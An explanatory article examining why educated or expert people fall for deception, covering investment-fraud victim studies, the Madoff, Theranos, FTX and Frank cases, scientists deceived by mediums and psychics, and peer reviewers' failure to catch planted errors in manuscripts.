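Several American studies have found that victims of investment fraud are better off, better educated or more financially literate than other people. In 2006 researchers for NASD, the forerunner of the brokerage regulator FINRA, reported that victims scored higher than non-victims on financial literacy questions. AARP's 2011 study described investment fraud victims as likely to be male, well educated and relatively well paid. In 2020 Marguerite DeLiema, Doug Shadel and Karla Pak found that known victims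 of investment fraud traded more often than other investors and were more likely to buy investments through unsolicited calls, emails or free-meal seminars.

Those habits bring investors into contact with more swindlers. In Kieffer and Mottola's survey, greater exposure accounted for the extra risk among graduates, but not for the extra risk among people who did well on a financial quiz.

Differences in who reports fraud could also distort the profile. DeLiema and colleagues point out that AARP recruited the victims it studied from people already known to law enforcement. If educated people are more likely to complain, or to recognise that a failed investment was a fraud, they will be overrepresented among those victims.

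The Health and Retirement Study avoids that problem by surveying people chosen at random, whether or not they had complained. Each additional $100,000 of wealth outside the home raised the chance of investment fraud by 0.17 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 4.9 percent. Education had no clear effect. Four more years of schooling went with about one extra victim per hundred people, but the margin of error runs from about one fewer to three more. The investment-fraud group had only about 60 people, too few to show whether graduates are at greater risk.

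### Thinking hard about a scam

*The Psychology of Scams* (2009) found that victims often knew more than average about the subject of the scam. Psychologists at the University of Exeter wrote the report for the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer regulator. People with experience of genuine lotteries and prize draws, for example, seemed more likely to fall for fake ones, and people with some knowledge of investments seemed more likely to fall for investment scams. Victims also reported putting more mental effort into analysing the offer than non-victims did.

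Comparing victims with non-victims is an unfair test of whether knowledge and careful thought make people more vulnerable to scams. Most people who escape a scam letter do so by throwing it away, which takes neither knowledge nor effort, while victims have read the letter and thought about it for long enough to reply. The Exeter psychologists noted that many non-victims may never give a scam a second glance. A fairer test would compare victims with people who studied the same offer and turned it down.

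Knowledge of a subject may also just be a sign of interest in it. People who enter prize draws every week know how the draws work, and are also the most likely to open an envelope announcing a win. In McGuire's terms, interest increases the chance of reception, regardless of its effect on yielding.

In the mock scam in Chicago, most volunteers were safe because they never spoke to the agent. They had slightly lower cognitive scores than the sceptics who spoke to the agent. Yu and colleagues call not engaging "far and away the best strategy" against fraud. It also means missing some genuine calls.

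### Where knowledge protects and where it selects

The knowledge that helps against impersonation is narrow and easy to teach. A person who has heard that criminals pose as government agencies has a reason to hang up, whatever their education. Specific awareness helped in the Rush experiment, and the Better Business Bureau reports described earlier showed the same pattern. Being knowledgeable is also unlikely to attract impersonators, because almost everyone has a bank account or a government file that someone could claim to be protecting.

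Falling for prize and lottery scams seems to depend more on interest and mood. In the Health and Retirement Study, neither financial literacy nor cognitive ability had a clear link with paying to collect a prize, but depression did. Each additional depressive symptom, on a scale of eight, was associated with a 0.8 percentage point higher chance of paying, compared with an overall rate of 4.3 percent. AARP found that lottery victims and investment victims differed in nearly every respect, including financial literacy, so a single profile combining them would not describe either group accurately.

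Financial knowledge can both lower and raise the risk of investment fraud. In the Health and Retirement Study, people who answered more of three financial questions correctly were slightly less likely to invest after a call or email from a stranger, but slightly more likely to invest after a free-meal seminar. Both results were significant only at the 10 percent level, and they rest on about 11 and 33 investors respectively. Stronger evidence shows that people with higher cognitive scores invested more often after these seminars, though some of what they bought was probably legitimate. People who understand shares may know not to buy them from a cold caller, but may also be more likely to accept an invitation to a dinner talk about investing.

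Three questions about interest, inflation and shares don't identify experts, though, and none of these surveys focused on people who invest for a living.

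## Why did sophisticated investors miss Madoff, Theranos and FTX?

Bernard Madoff ran a respected stockbroking firm in New York and had chaired the NASDAQ stock market. He also quietly managed money for rich families, charities and professional funds. In December 2008 he confessed that this second business was a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays earlier investors with money from later ones. He put the losses at $50 billion, though much of that was profit he had invented. The trustee who wound up the firm later estimated that investors had lost $17 billion to $20 billion of the money they had put in.

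Many of those investors were professionals, who are supposed to carry out due diligence, meaning the checks a buyer makes before handing over money.

### The strategy Madoff claimed to use

Harry Markopolos managed options for a Boston investment firm. In late 1999 a colleague told him about Madoff's returns, and the firm asked him to copy them. Markopolos later explained Madoff's supposed strategy to Congress (*Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, 2009). Madoff claimed to buy 30 to 35 stocks that together tracked the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. He also claimed to sell call options, which give the buyer the right to buy the index at a set price, and to buy put options, which give the buyer the right to sell it at a set price.

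Suppose the index stands at 100, and Madoff holds its shares, sells calls at 105 and buys puts at 95. If the market falls to 90, the puts limit his loss to about 5. If it rises to 110, the call buyers take the gain above 105. Between 95 and 105, his gain or loss matches that of the shares, apart from dividends and the price of the options. A fund like this should make money in most good months and lose a little in most bad ones.

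Markopolos took his doubts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. His March 2001 notes, now among the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), cover 87 months of Madoff's results. The stock market fell in 26 of those months, but Madoff reported a loss in only three. In August 1998, when the market fell 14.6 percent, he reported a gain of 0.3 percent.

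Luck can't plausibly explain so few losing months. Even if the options had halved the risk of a losing month, from about 30 percent to 15 percent, and each month were independent of the others, the chance of three or fewer losses in 87 months would be only about one in 2,000.

Madoff's returns had a correlation of just 0.06 with the market. Markopolos would have expected about 0.5, because the profits supposedly came from shares that tracked the market.

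The size of the options market also cast doubt on Madoff's claims. According to the marketing document Markopolos studied, Madoff's options covered the same value as his shares. In May 2000, all the outstanding calls on the index at the Chicago exchange covered about $8 billion. Markopolos believed that Madoff managed between $3 billion and $7 billion, so the fund would have needed between 38 and 88 percent of those calls, and other traders would have noticed such a large customer. At that size the strategy was highly implausible but not quite impossible. It became impossible as the fund grew, and *Risk* magazine's *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress* reports Markopolos's later statement that the claimed positions were several times larger than the whole exchange-traded market.

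Markopolos told Congress that he suspected fraud within five minutes and had proved it in under four hours. He had an advantage over most investors because he had run a similar product and knew that it lost money in bad months. He was also less certain in his 2001 notes than in his testimony. He wrote that he had no hard evidence and that the returns might be real but come from another source, such as front-running, which means trading ahead of customers' orders at their expense. He largely gave up this idea in 2002, when he learned that Madoff was still accepting new money. A front-runner would have turned it away because it would have lowered his returns and made him easier to catch.

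### What the regulator missed

H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, investigated why the agency hadn't caught Madoff. Kotz (2009) reported in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that the SEC had received six substantial complaints since 1992, including several versions of Markopolos's complaint. The staff carried out three examinations and two investigations but never confirmed with an independent third party that Madoff was trading at all.

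SEC staff came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud several times. In 1992 they wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which tracks who holds American shares, but got them from Madoff instead. In 2004 examiners drafted a letter asking the brokers' regulator NASD for trading data, then didn't send it because the data would have taken too long to review. Examiners in another office wrote to an institution that Madoff had named as handling his trades, and it replied that his account showed no activity. The official who received the reply did nothing about it. Enforcement staff later learned from NASD that Madoff had held no options on a particular date, and also let the matter drop.

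Madoff told Kotz's office that he had expected to be caught in 2006, after he gave investigators his Depository Trust Company account number. He was astonished when nobody followed it up.

Markopolos blames ignorance, saying that most of the SEC's lawyers couldn't follow his analysis and that the official who understood it best, Ed Manion, had worked as a trader and portfolio manager. The SEC Office of Inspector General also later found that enforcement staff had trouble understanding Madoff's business. This fits the view that expertise protects people mainly inside their own field, although people don't need to understand options to see a problem with an account that has no transactions.

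Levine's truth-default theory doesn't fully explain the failure either, because the SEC's staff had warnings and contradictions to make them suspicious. They asked Madoff about their doubts and accepted his answers. The Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized* reports that he explained his steady returns to investigators in 2006 by saying, "Some people feel the market."

In the hearing published as the House Committee on Financial Services' *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009), Markopolos estimated that the fraud grew during the delay, from between $3 billion and $7 billion when he first warned the SEC in 2000 to $30 billion when he sent a much longer report in 2005.

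### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos in 2003, when she was 19. She claimed that its machines could run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. The SEC alleged in 2018 that she and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, had raised more than $700 million through false claims. Theranos's own analyser could perform only about 12 of the more than 200 tests it offered, and the company ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines. Holmes had also claimed that the US military was using her technology in Afghanistan, and that revenue would exceed $100 million in 2014, but revenue that year was a little over $100,000. A jury convicted her of defrauding investors in January 2022, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

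Theranos's directors at various times included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger and the future defence secretary James Mattis. A heart surgeon turned senator and a former head of the Centers for Disease Control also served, but neither specialised in laboratory testing. Mattis testified that he hadn't known Theranos was testing patients' blood on other companies' machines. In depositions that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2017, former directors said they hadn't followed up on press reports about this. They also had little power to act, since Elizabeth Holmes controlled more than 99 percent of the votes, according to *Bad Blood* (2018) by John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the company.

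Theranos gave investors binders that included a favourable report with Pfizer's logo on it. Theranos had written the report, and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, admitted at her trial that she had added the logo herself. A Pfizer scientist, Shane Weber, had assessed Theranos in 2008, found its answers evasive and advised against working with it. Investors could probably have learned this by phoning Pfizer.

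Other specialists were also doubtful. Phyllis Gardner, a professor of medicine at Stanford, told Holmes that an early version of her idea wouldn't work. In 2015, before the scandal broke, the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis complained in a medical journal that Theranos had published almost nothing for other scientists to check. Bill Maris, who ran Google's venture fund, said that one of his life-science investors had gone to a pharmacy for a Theranos test, where the staff wanted to draw blood from a vein instead of pricking a finger. The fund didn't invest.

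Some specialists were deceived too. Partner Fund Management, a hedge fund with long experience of health-care companies, invested $96 million in Theranos. Its manager, Brian Grossman, testified that when he went for a test, the staff drew blood from his vein as well. Google's fund treated this as a reason not to invest, but Grossman asked Balwani, who was deceiving him, to explain it. Balwani said it was because of the particular tests Grossman's doctor had ordered.

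### FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who also owned most of the trading firm Alameda Research. FTX let Alameda spend about $8 billion of customers' money, and collapsed in November 2022 when customers tried to withdraw their deposits. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

The venture firm Sequoia lost about $214 million on FTX. It told its own investors that it had checked the company rigorously, and that FTX had made a profit in 2021 on about $1 billion in revenue. Singapore's state investment company, Temasek, lost $275 million after about eight months of checks. It said it had read audited accounts, taken outside advice on regulation and computer security, and talked to people who knew the company. Matt Huang, whose firm Paradigm invested $278 million, testified that he had worried about FTX's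 lack of a proper board. He had also asked whether Alameda received special treatment on the exchange, and FTX had told him it didn't.

John Ray, the lawyer who took over FTX in bankruptcy, had done the same job at the energy company Enron after its accounting fraud. He told the court that he had never seen such a complete failure of controls. FTX had no full list of its bank accounts, many of its companies had never held a board meeting, and managers approved payments by posting emojis in an online chat. Ray also found that FTX had secretly exempted Alameda from the rule that automatically closed other customers' losing trades, and he had serious doubts about the audited accounts.

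Temasek checked FTX for eight months but apparently missed the question that mattered, whether FTX still held its customers' deposits. An outsider buying about 1 percent of a company may not be able to demand proof of this. But investors could see that FTX had no independent board and that its owner also owned one of its largest customers, and they still invested.

### Has diligence improved?

In September 2021, the month Holmes's trial opened, JPMorgan Chase paid $175 million for Frank, a company that helped American students apply for financial aid. The bank wanted Frank's customers. Frank's founder, Charlie Javice, claimed it had more than 4 million, but it had fewer than 300,000.

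JPMorgan asked to see Frank's customer list. Javice objected on privacy grounds and agreed to let an outside data company check it instead. She paid a mathematics professor $18,000 to generate a list of fictitious students. The data company confirmed the number of entries but didn't check whether the people existed. In early 2022 JPMorgan sent marketing emails to 400,000 of the supposed customers, and only about 28 percent arrived, compared with the bank's usual 99 percent. Contacting even 20 people from the list before the purchase would have revealed the fraud, because hardly any would have heard of Frank.

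A jury convicted Javice in March 2025, and Judge Alvin Hellerstein sentenced her to just over seven years. He said JPMorgan had a lot to blame itself for, but that he was punishing her conduct, not the bank's stupidity.

Frank's sale shows that, 13 years after Madoff confessed, a large bank could still make the SEC's mistake of letting the person under suspicion choose the evidence. It doesn't show whether diligence has improved overall, because buyers rarely announce the frauds they catch. The sale took place before FTX failed, so it can't show whether investors learned from its collapse.

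### Relying on other people's checks

Stephen Greenspan, an American psychologist, lost a good part of his retirement savings to Madoff just as he was publishing a book about gullibility. In *Fooled by Ponzi (and Madoff)*, he says he knew almost nothing about finance and was too lazy to learn. His rule was to find someone who knew more and trust their judgement, an approach that had worked for him before.

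Greenspan had invested through a feeder fund, which collects money and passes it on to another manager. He isn't sure anyone mentioned Madoff's name. The adviser who recommended the fund was a friend of his sister's, and had put his own savings into it and borrowed against his house to invest more. Being good at spotting lies would not have helped Greenspan, because the adviser believed what he was saying.

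Greenspan's expertise was in gullibility, not investment, so his loss is weak evidence about whether expertise protects people in their own field. A friend who understood finance warned him, but Greenspan attributed the warning to the friend's cynicism.

The professionals also relied on each other, and each one's involvement made the next investor feel safer. Kotz found that Madoff reassured hesitant investors by telling them that the SEC had examined him. Daniel Mosley, a lawyer whose clients included Kissinger, testified that he invested about $6 million in Theranos and introduced Holmes to several of America's richest families.

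Investors are much less likely to catch a fraud when they copy one another instead of checking for themselves. Suppose careful diligence catches a fraud half the time. If five funds investigate separately, the chance that all five miss it is one in 32. If four of them follow the first, the chance is one in two. An investor who sees five respected names on a list usually can't tell whether the five investigated separately or followed one another.

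Most members of the Theranos board were known for their careers in diplomacy or the military. They could judge whether the army might want a portable blood tester, but not whether the machine worked. Their presence may still have led investors to assume that someone had checked that it did.

### Reasons not to ask

Some people who sold Madoff's fund to others had strong reasons not to look closely. Madoff charged only commissions on his supposed trades and let feeder funds collect the large fees that hedge fund managers normally keep. Suppose a feeder fund placed $7 billion with him and charged its clients 1 percent of their assets and 20 percent of their gains. If Madoff reported an annual return of 8 percent, the fund would earn $182 million that year. It would lose this income if anyone there proved that he was a fraud.

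The largest feeder fund, Fairfield Sentry, had more than $7 billion with Madoff. In 2007 a colleague of Markopolos's questioned its head of risk management for 45 minutes and concluded that the fund wasn't asking the questions one would expect. InvestmentNews' *The lessons of Bernie* later warned financial advisers that such funds have a conflict of interest because they earn money by bringing in clients.

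Some investors asked a good question and then ignored the answer. Markopolos told the SEC about a London fund that wanted a major accounting firm to verify Madoff's results. Madoff refused, saying that only his brother could audit him, to preserve secrecy. The fund gave him more than $200 million anyway because his returns were so steady. His official auditor was a three-person firm in a strip mall, according to The Week's *Madoff*, and no independent custodian held the investors' assets.

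Fear of missing a deal had a similar effect on Theranos's investors. Lisa Peterson, who managed money for the DeVos family, testified that her team avoided checking too much because they feared Holmes would stop inviting them to invest. The family invested $100 million. Carreyrou describes the same worry at the pharmacy chain Walgreens. Its laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, became suspicious when Theranos wouldn't let him see its laboratory, but executives went ahead, partly because they feared their rival CVS would get the deal.

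For a venture firm, the fear of missing a great company can be reasonable. A stake in a start-up can lose all its value but can also grow thirtyfold, so turning down one great company may cost more than funding several frauds. Sequoia told its investors that gains of about $7.5 billion in the same fund far outweighed the loss on FTX. The calculation is different for a retired person with most of their savings in one place. Greenspan, who invested only part of his savings with Madoff, thinks the victims' worst mistake was giving Madoff everything.

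Some of Madoff's investors had another reason to stay that only a sophisticated person would have thought of. Several people who ran funds invested with him told Markopolos that the profits really came from his brokerage business, where he could see customers' orders before they went through. Two of them said Madoff covered their losses in bad months. They had noticed that the official explanation didn't work and settled on one in which someone else was losing money.

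Markopolos presented these conversations to the SEC as hearsay, so they don't show how common the belief was, but they are some of the best evidence that knowledge can make a person easier to deceive. A beginner wouldn't have known that order flow was valuable and might have found the steady returns baffling, while the funds' managers knew enough to invent an explanation for them. Their mistake resembles the biased elaboration seen in persuasion experiments.

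### The investors who walked away

Kotz found that many private firms had looked at Madoff and decided against investing. They had no power to demand documents, and they relied on the same warning signs that the SEC dismissed. Some thought his strategy too simple to produce such returns. Others couldn't find anyone who had traded options with him.

Joel Tillinghast, a fund manager at Fidelity, dropped his plans to study Madoff's methods after talking to Markopolos in 2000. The French bank Société Générale sent a team to visit Madoff in 2003 and then barred its investment bank from dealing with him. The advisory firm Aksia warned its clients against investing with him after looking into his tiny auditor. A partner at Peak Partners, a Geneva firm, reached the right conclusion by piecing together information from outside Madoff's company, according to the firm's own account, which the hedge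 fund journalist Knab published.

The share of experts whom Madoff fooled is unknown because nobody has counted all the firms that examined him. Markopolos says that hundreds of knowledgeable people knew Madoff was a fraud, and Greenspan mentions 15 feeder funds. If 200 firms had examined Madoff and he had fooled only those 15, the share would be 7.5 percent. But "hundreds" is a guess, and after a fraud comes to light, many people claim that they had suspected it.

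Markopolos's 2002 trip to Europe suggests a much higher share. He met 14 French and Swiss private banks and funds, and all of them boasted of special access to Madoff. Those 14 weren't a fair sample either, since he was travelling with Access International, which sent its own clients' money to Madoff and probably introduced Markopolos to others who did the same.

Most of the people who walked away from Madoff kept quiet. JPMorgan, his bank, told the British authorities in October 2008 that his returns looked too good to be true, and it withdrew most of its own money from funds that invested with him. It didn't warn the American authorities, and in 2014 it paid $1.7 billion to resolve criminal charges over that failure. Because so few doubters spoke up, anyone who judged Madoff by his investors saw mainly those who had stayed.

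## Why were eminent scientists fooled by mediums and psychics?

The SEC's staff let Madoff supply much of the evidence about himself. A century earlier, several eminent scientists made a similar mistake with mediums, who claimed that the dead spoke or acted through them. At a séance, people usually sat in a circle in the dark. Objects moved, messages appeared on slates, and sometimes a figure in white walked out from behind a curtain.

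William Crookes, the chemist who discovered thallium, declared in 1874 that one of these figures, "Katie King", was a real spirit rather than the young medium Florence Cook in costume. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, accepted the messages on slates as genuine. Oliver Lodge, a pioneer of radio, and Charles Richet, a French physiologist who later won a Nobel Prize, believed that the Italian medium Eusapia Palladino could move objects without touching them.

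The German astrophysicist Johann Zöllner tested the American medium Henry Slade. Zöllner sealed the ends of a cord together, and knots appeared in the loop. Nobody can knot a closed loop in three-dimensional space without cutting it, so he concluded that spirits were using a fourth dimension. A simpler explanation is that Slade swapped the cord for one he had knotted earlier. Zöllner also supplied two solid rings made of different woods for the spirits to link, which would have been much harder to fake. The rings were never linked, but they turned up around a table leg, and Zöllner counted this as a success.

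Some of the scientists' tests could not have caught a cheat. In 1905 Richet had a "spirit" in Algiers blow through a tube into a barium solution that turns cloudy on contact with carbon dioxide. The solution turned cloudy, which showed that the "spirit" was breathing, but a person in costume would have produced the same result.

### Crookes and the galvanometer

Crookes used a more sophisticated control in February 1875 to test the American performer Anna Eva Fay at his house in London. She sat in his darkened library holding two metal handles while Crookes and his guests watched from the next room. The handles were part of a circuit that ran through her body to a galvanometer, which measures current. If she let go of a handle, the current would stop. If she joined the handles with a wire, the current would jump, because a wire conducts much better than a person.

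The current kept flowing, yet a bell rang in the library and a hand passed objects out to the guests. Crookes took this as evidence that something other than Fay was moving things.

The magician Harry Houdini wrote in 1924 that Fay had told him how she passed Crookes's electrical test. She had gripped one handle behind her knee, so the current ran through her leg and left one hand free. Fay was retired and telling the story half a century later, but the method is plausible. The galvanometer showed that she was still in the circuit, and Crookes took this to mean that both her hands were on the handles.

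### Faraday's pointer

In 1853 there was a craze for table-turning, in which people rested their hands on a table and it seemed to move by itself. Michael Faraday suspected that the sitters were pushing the table without realising it. *Faraday to the Editor of the Times 28 June 1853* explains how he tested this by measuring what their hands were doing.

Faraday first tied together pieces of sandpaper, glass, clay, wood and other materials, and put the bundle between a sitter's hands and the table. The table still moved, so nobody could later object that his apparatus had blocked some unknown force.

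He then had sitters rest their hands on a piece of cardboard that could slide across the table. A light lever pivoted on the table, with its short arm attached to the cardboard and its long arm serving as a pointer. The pointer would move left if the table moved left before the hands did, and right if the hands pushed left first.

When the sitters couldn't see the pointer, it showed their hands pushing in the direction they wanted the table to go, although they believed they were pressing straight down. When they could see the pointer, it stayed steady and the table didn't move, however long they tried.

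Faraday called his sitters honourable and candid, and their honesty made his job easier. Once the pointer showed them that they were pushing the table, they stopped. A dishonest medium could have kept her hands still and lifted the table with her foot. His experiment is therefore good evidence that a scientist can expose self-deception, but weaker evidence that one can expose fraud.

### Wallace's slates

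Wallace once examined two slates, tied them together and put his hand on top of them, with the medium's hand on his. A minute or two later he opened them and found several lines of writing inside. He insisted that "any substitution was simply impossible".

A medium who distracted Wallace for a few seconds before he tied the slates could have swapped one for a slate that already had writing on its inner face. Wallace was sure that nothing like this had happened. Richard Hodgson, who investigated such claims for Britain's Society for Psychical Research, thought Wallace's certainty was very weak evidence.

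Hodgson had worked with Samuel Davey, an amateur conjuror who gave fake séances, after which the sitters wrote down what they had seen. *The Mal-Observation Report* (Hodgson and Davey, 2026), a new edition of work first published in 1887 and 1892, shows that the sitters consistently misremembered, left out or invented details. One woman was wrongly confident that her hand had never left the slates and that she had never lost sight of them.

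Hodgson (1893), in *Reply to Mr. Alfred Russel Wallace*, reconstructs one of Davey's tricks from memory. Davey wanted the "spirits" to quote page 12, line 8 of a book, so he put exactly 20 pieces of chalk in a box. Three sitters took handfuls, and the numbers came to 11, 6 and 3. Davey then shared out the last sitter's chalks:

page: 11 + 1 = 12

line: 6 + 2 = 8

Because the total was fixed, the leftover chalks would always make up the right numbers, provided the first sitter took no more than 12 and the second no more than 8. One witness wrote that the medium had divided the last three chalks. Another wrote that he and a fellow sitter had divided them, which left out the step that made the trick work.

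Wallace responded by concluding that Davey was a medium. He asked whether Davey's methods could explain the slate-writing he himself had seen, assuming he had described it correctly. Hodgson thought this was the wrong question, since the fake séances had shown that such descriptions were unreliable. Hodgson's argument doesn't prove that a medium tricked Wallace, but it means that Wallace's account couldn't rule out trickery.

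### Modern fake séances

The British psychologist Richard Wiseman and his colleagues have run similar experiments. For *Belief in the paranormal and suggestion in the seance room* (Wiseman, Greening and Smith, 2003), they held séances in the dark with luminous objects. The person leading the séance sometimes said that a still object was moving or that a moving object was still. Two weeks later, participants answered questions about what had happened.

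Wiseman and Greening (2005), in *'It's still bending'*, showed people a video of a fake psychic putting down a bent key. Some heard him suggest that it was still bending. The table gives the shares of people who reported something false. The figures for the key come from The Psychologist.

| False report | After a suggestion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A still object moved (first séance experiment) | 31% | 10% |
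| A still object moved (second séance experiment) | 11% | 10% |
| A moving object stayed still (second séance experiment) | 86% | 9% |
| A bent key went on bending | 40% | 5% |

Suggestion clearly worked for the key and for the table in the first séance experiment, but telling people that a still bell was moving had no effect in the second séance experiment. The 86 percent figure may be too high, because the object was a flat slate and the comparison object was a candlestick, which may have been easier to see. In a repeat of the experiment with the key, people who said the key kept bending were more confident than the others and less likely to remember that the psychic had suggested it.

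Believers in the paranormal were not much worse witnesses than disbelievers. In the first séance experiment, 36 percent of believers and 33 percent of disbelievers said that the table had moved, though more believers were unsure. Belief made no difference to reports about the key. It had a much larger effect on whether people thought that what they had witnessed was paranormal. In the first séance experiment, 40 percent of believers thought that some of the events were genuinely paranormal, compared with 3 percent of disbelievers.

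A sceptical scientist might therefore misremember a séance about as badly as a believer without being converted by it. The evidence is indirect, because the séance participants were attendees at a convention about strange phenomena, and nobody compared scientists with anyone else.

### Who caught the mediums?

Both scientists and magicians exposed mediums. In 1876 the zoologist Ray Lankester snatched a slate from Henry Slade before the spirits were supposed to have started writing, and found the message already there. Lankester took Slade to court, and Charles Darwin gave £10 towards the costs. The magician John Nevil Maskelyne testified against Slade, and Wallace testified in his defence. A magistrate convicted Slade, but he won his appeal on a technicality and left the country. Zöllner began testing him in 1877.

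A committee from the University of Pennsylvania investigated mediums, including Slade, from 1884 to 1887. All ten members said at the outset that they were neutral or sympathetic to spiritualism, but they found or suspected fraud in every case.

Scientists with similar training also disagreed about the same medium. The engineer William Crawford wrote three books endorsing Kathleen Goligher, a medium in Belfast, and proposed that rods of "ectoplasm", a substance mediums supposedly gave off, lifted her table. The physicist Edmund Fournier d'Albe exposed her as a fraud in 1921.

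Knowing conjuring tricks helped, but it wasn't always enough. In 1895 Hodgson deliberately held Palladino's hand loosely at a séance in Cambridge and caught her slipping it free. In 1908 the Society for Psychical Research sent three investigators to Naples, two of them skilled in conjuring. They caught Palladino cheating but still concluded that some of her effects were genuine.

### Uri Geller at the Stanford Research Institute

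In 1973 the physicists Harold Puthoff and Russell Targ tested Uri Geller, an Israeli performer famous for bending spoons, at the Stanford Research Institute in California. In most trials, Geller sat in a shielded room while someone outside chose and drew a picture, which he then tried to reproduce.

Geller made drawings in 10 of 13 trials. Two judges who hadn't taken part matched all ten to the right pictures. The chance of doing that by guessing is one in 10!, or about one in 3.6 million, but the judges could use each picture only once, so nine obvious matches would have settled the tenth. In ten trials with a die in a closed steel box, Geller declined to answer twice and named the top face correctly the other eight times. The chance of guessing all eight is about one in 1.7 million. With 100 pictures in sealed envelopes, he did no better than chance.

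*Nature* published the results in 1974 and acknowledged in an editorial that its referees had found weaknesses in the design. Time's *New Flap over Uri* reports that parapsychologists were jubilant, while some sceptics feared publication would make their claims look respectable. Puthoff and Targ didn't claim that Geller could bend metal with his mind, because they hadn't managed to observe it under proper controls.

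The psychologists David Marks and Richard Kammann later argued that Geller could have looked through a hole in the wall of the shielded room, or listened to the experimenters over an intercom. Puthoff and Targ had reported that the intercom carried sound only out of the room and that they had found no leaks. A hole also wouldn't explain every trial, since one picture was in an office 475 metres away. But Puthoff and Targ didn't say in their *Nature* report whether Geller touched the box containing the die. They stood by their results in a later book, *Mind-Reach*. *Psychics and Scientists*, a critical review of that book, notes that they admitted many of its other striking stories came from conditions too loose to count as hard evidence.

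John Taylor, a mathematician at King's College London, initially ruled out fraud as an explanation for Geller's metal-bending but later became sceptical, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *Metal-Bending Research*. Film had shown that children who claimed the same power were bending objects with their hands and feet.

### Project Alpha

The American magician James Randi ran a more direct test of whether scientists could catch a cheat. When Washington University in St Louis opened a laboratory for psychical research in 1979, with $500,000 from the aircraft manufacturer James McDonnell, Randi wrote to its director, the physicist Peter Phillips, with advice on preventing trickery. Two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Mike Edwards, separately volunteered as psychics. Randi had told them to confess if anyone asked whether they were faking.

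They soon outperformed all the other volunteers. One of their methods was to swap the labels on cutlery, so that a spoon seemed to have changed shape when the researchers measured it again. After Phillips heard rumours that the two were working with Randi, he tightened the controls, and their results fell sharply.

Randi revealed the hoax at a press conference in 1983 and said the laboratory could have avoided it by taking his advice. Phillips's group had described its work as exploratory, which is weaker than claiming proof. Some parapsychologists objected that it was unethical to plant liars in someone else's research. Project Alpha involved only one laboratory, so it can't show how often scientists fall for such tricks. But stricter procedures helped there, even though the researchers had no more scientific training than before.

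### Nature doesn't cheat

The science writer Martin Gardner argued that scientists are easy for psychics to fool because they are used to studying things like electrons, which don't cheat. Physicists rarely deal with anyone trying to produce a false result, apart from the occasional colleague who fabricates data.

This could make some good scientific habits misleading. Scientists repeat measurements to reduce random error, but a medium gets more practice with each séance. Statistics can rule out luck but not trickery. Suppose that before the test, a scientist put the chance that Geller could read minds at one in a million, and the chance that he could get past the controls at one in twenty. A mind reader and a successful trickster would be about equally likely to reproduce the drawings, so after the test, trickery would still be 50,000 times as likely as mind reading.

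The argument that scientific training may leave people unprepared for trickery explains the cases of Crookes's galvanometer and Richet's barium solution well. But Lankester and Fournier d'Albe also studied nature for a living, and they caught cheats, so the training doesn't stop scientists from looking for trickery.

Bereavement is another common explanation. Crookes took up spiritualism after his younger brother died in 1867. In 1916, the year his wife died, he accepted a photograph of her spirit as genuine, though Lodge recognised it as a double exposure. But Lodge had argued for life after death years before his son Raymond died in the First World War, and Wallace was already a believer when his eldest son died in 1874. Those deaths may have strengthened the two men's beliefs but can't have started them.

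Prior belief probably mattered more. Zöllner was already interested in a fourth dimension when he met Slade, so the knots seemed to him to confirm his theory.

Reputation could also make it harder for scientists to withdraw a claim. Crookes told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in 1898 that he had nothing to retract. Taylor did publicly change his mind, though, so a reversal was possible.

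Most scientists of Crookes's time never accepted the mediums' claims, and the Royal Society rejected his paper on them in 1871. But many of these scientists had never tested a medium, while Crookes and Lodge attended séances for years. The few famous believers are therefore weak evidence of how often scientists who investigated mediums were deceived.

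## How do fabricated papers pass expert review?

The Royal Society rejected Crookes's paper on mediums after asking people who knew the subject whether the work was good enough. Most scientific journals now make a similar check, called peer review, before they publish. An editor sends a manuscript to two or three specialists, usually unpaid and anonymous, who recommend accepting it, rejecting it or asking for changes. If expertise protects people in their own field, it should do so here, because reviewers have time to think and know they are supposed to look for faults.

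Reviewers see a paper's text, tables and graphs, but rarely the laboratory, the participants or the original records. According to *From novice to expert*, journals typically ask them whether the researchers addressed their question rigorously, whether the study design is sound, and whether the discussion claims more than the data support. All of these questions presuppose that the data are real. Someone who invents data can describe an excellent design because no practical problems arise in an experiment that was never run.

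A reviewer who doubts that the data exist has to ask for them, which can sound like an accusation. The editors of *EXCLI Journal* describe this dilemma in *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* and add that fabricated manuscripts aren't necessarily easy to recognise. Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, editor of *Molecular Brain*, thinks the whole system rests on the assumption that researchers are honest. In *No raw data, no science* (2020), he writes that editors and reviewers who see something suspicious tend to assume it is an honest mistake, much as Levine's truth-default theory would predict.

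### Errors planted on purpose

Several researchers have tested reviewers by putting errors into a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers report. In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent an invented drug trial to the reviewers of an American journal of emergency medicine. The same year, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, inserted errors into a paper it was about to publish. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues analysed a larger trial in which *BMJ* reviewers each received three doctored papers.

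| Experiment | Reviewers | Errors planted | Typical number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major | 3.4 |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 607 | 9 major | 2.6 |

About two thirds of Baxt's reviewers failed to notice that the paper's conclusions didn't follow from its results. In Godlee's experiment, no reviewer found more than five errors, and 16 percent found none.

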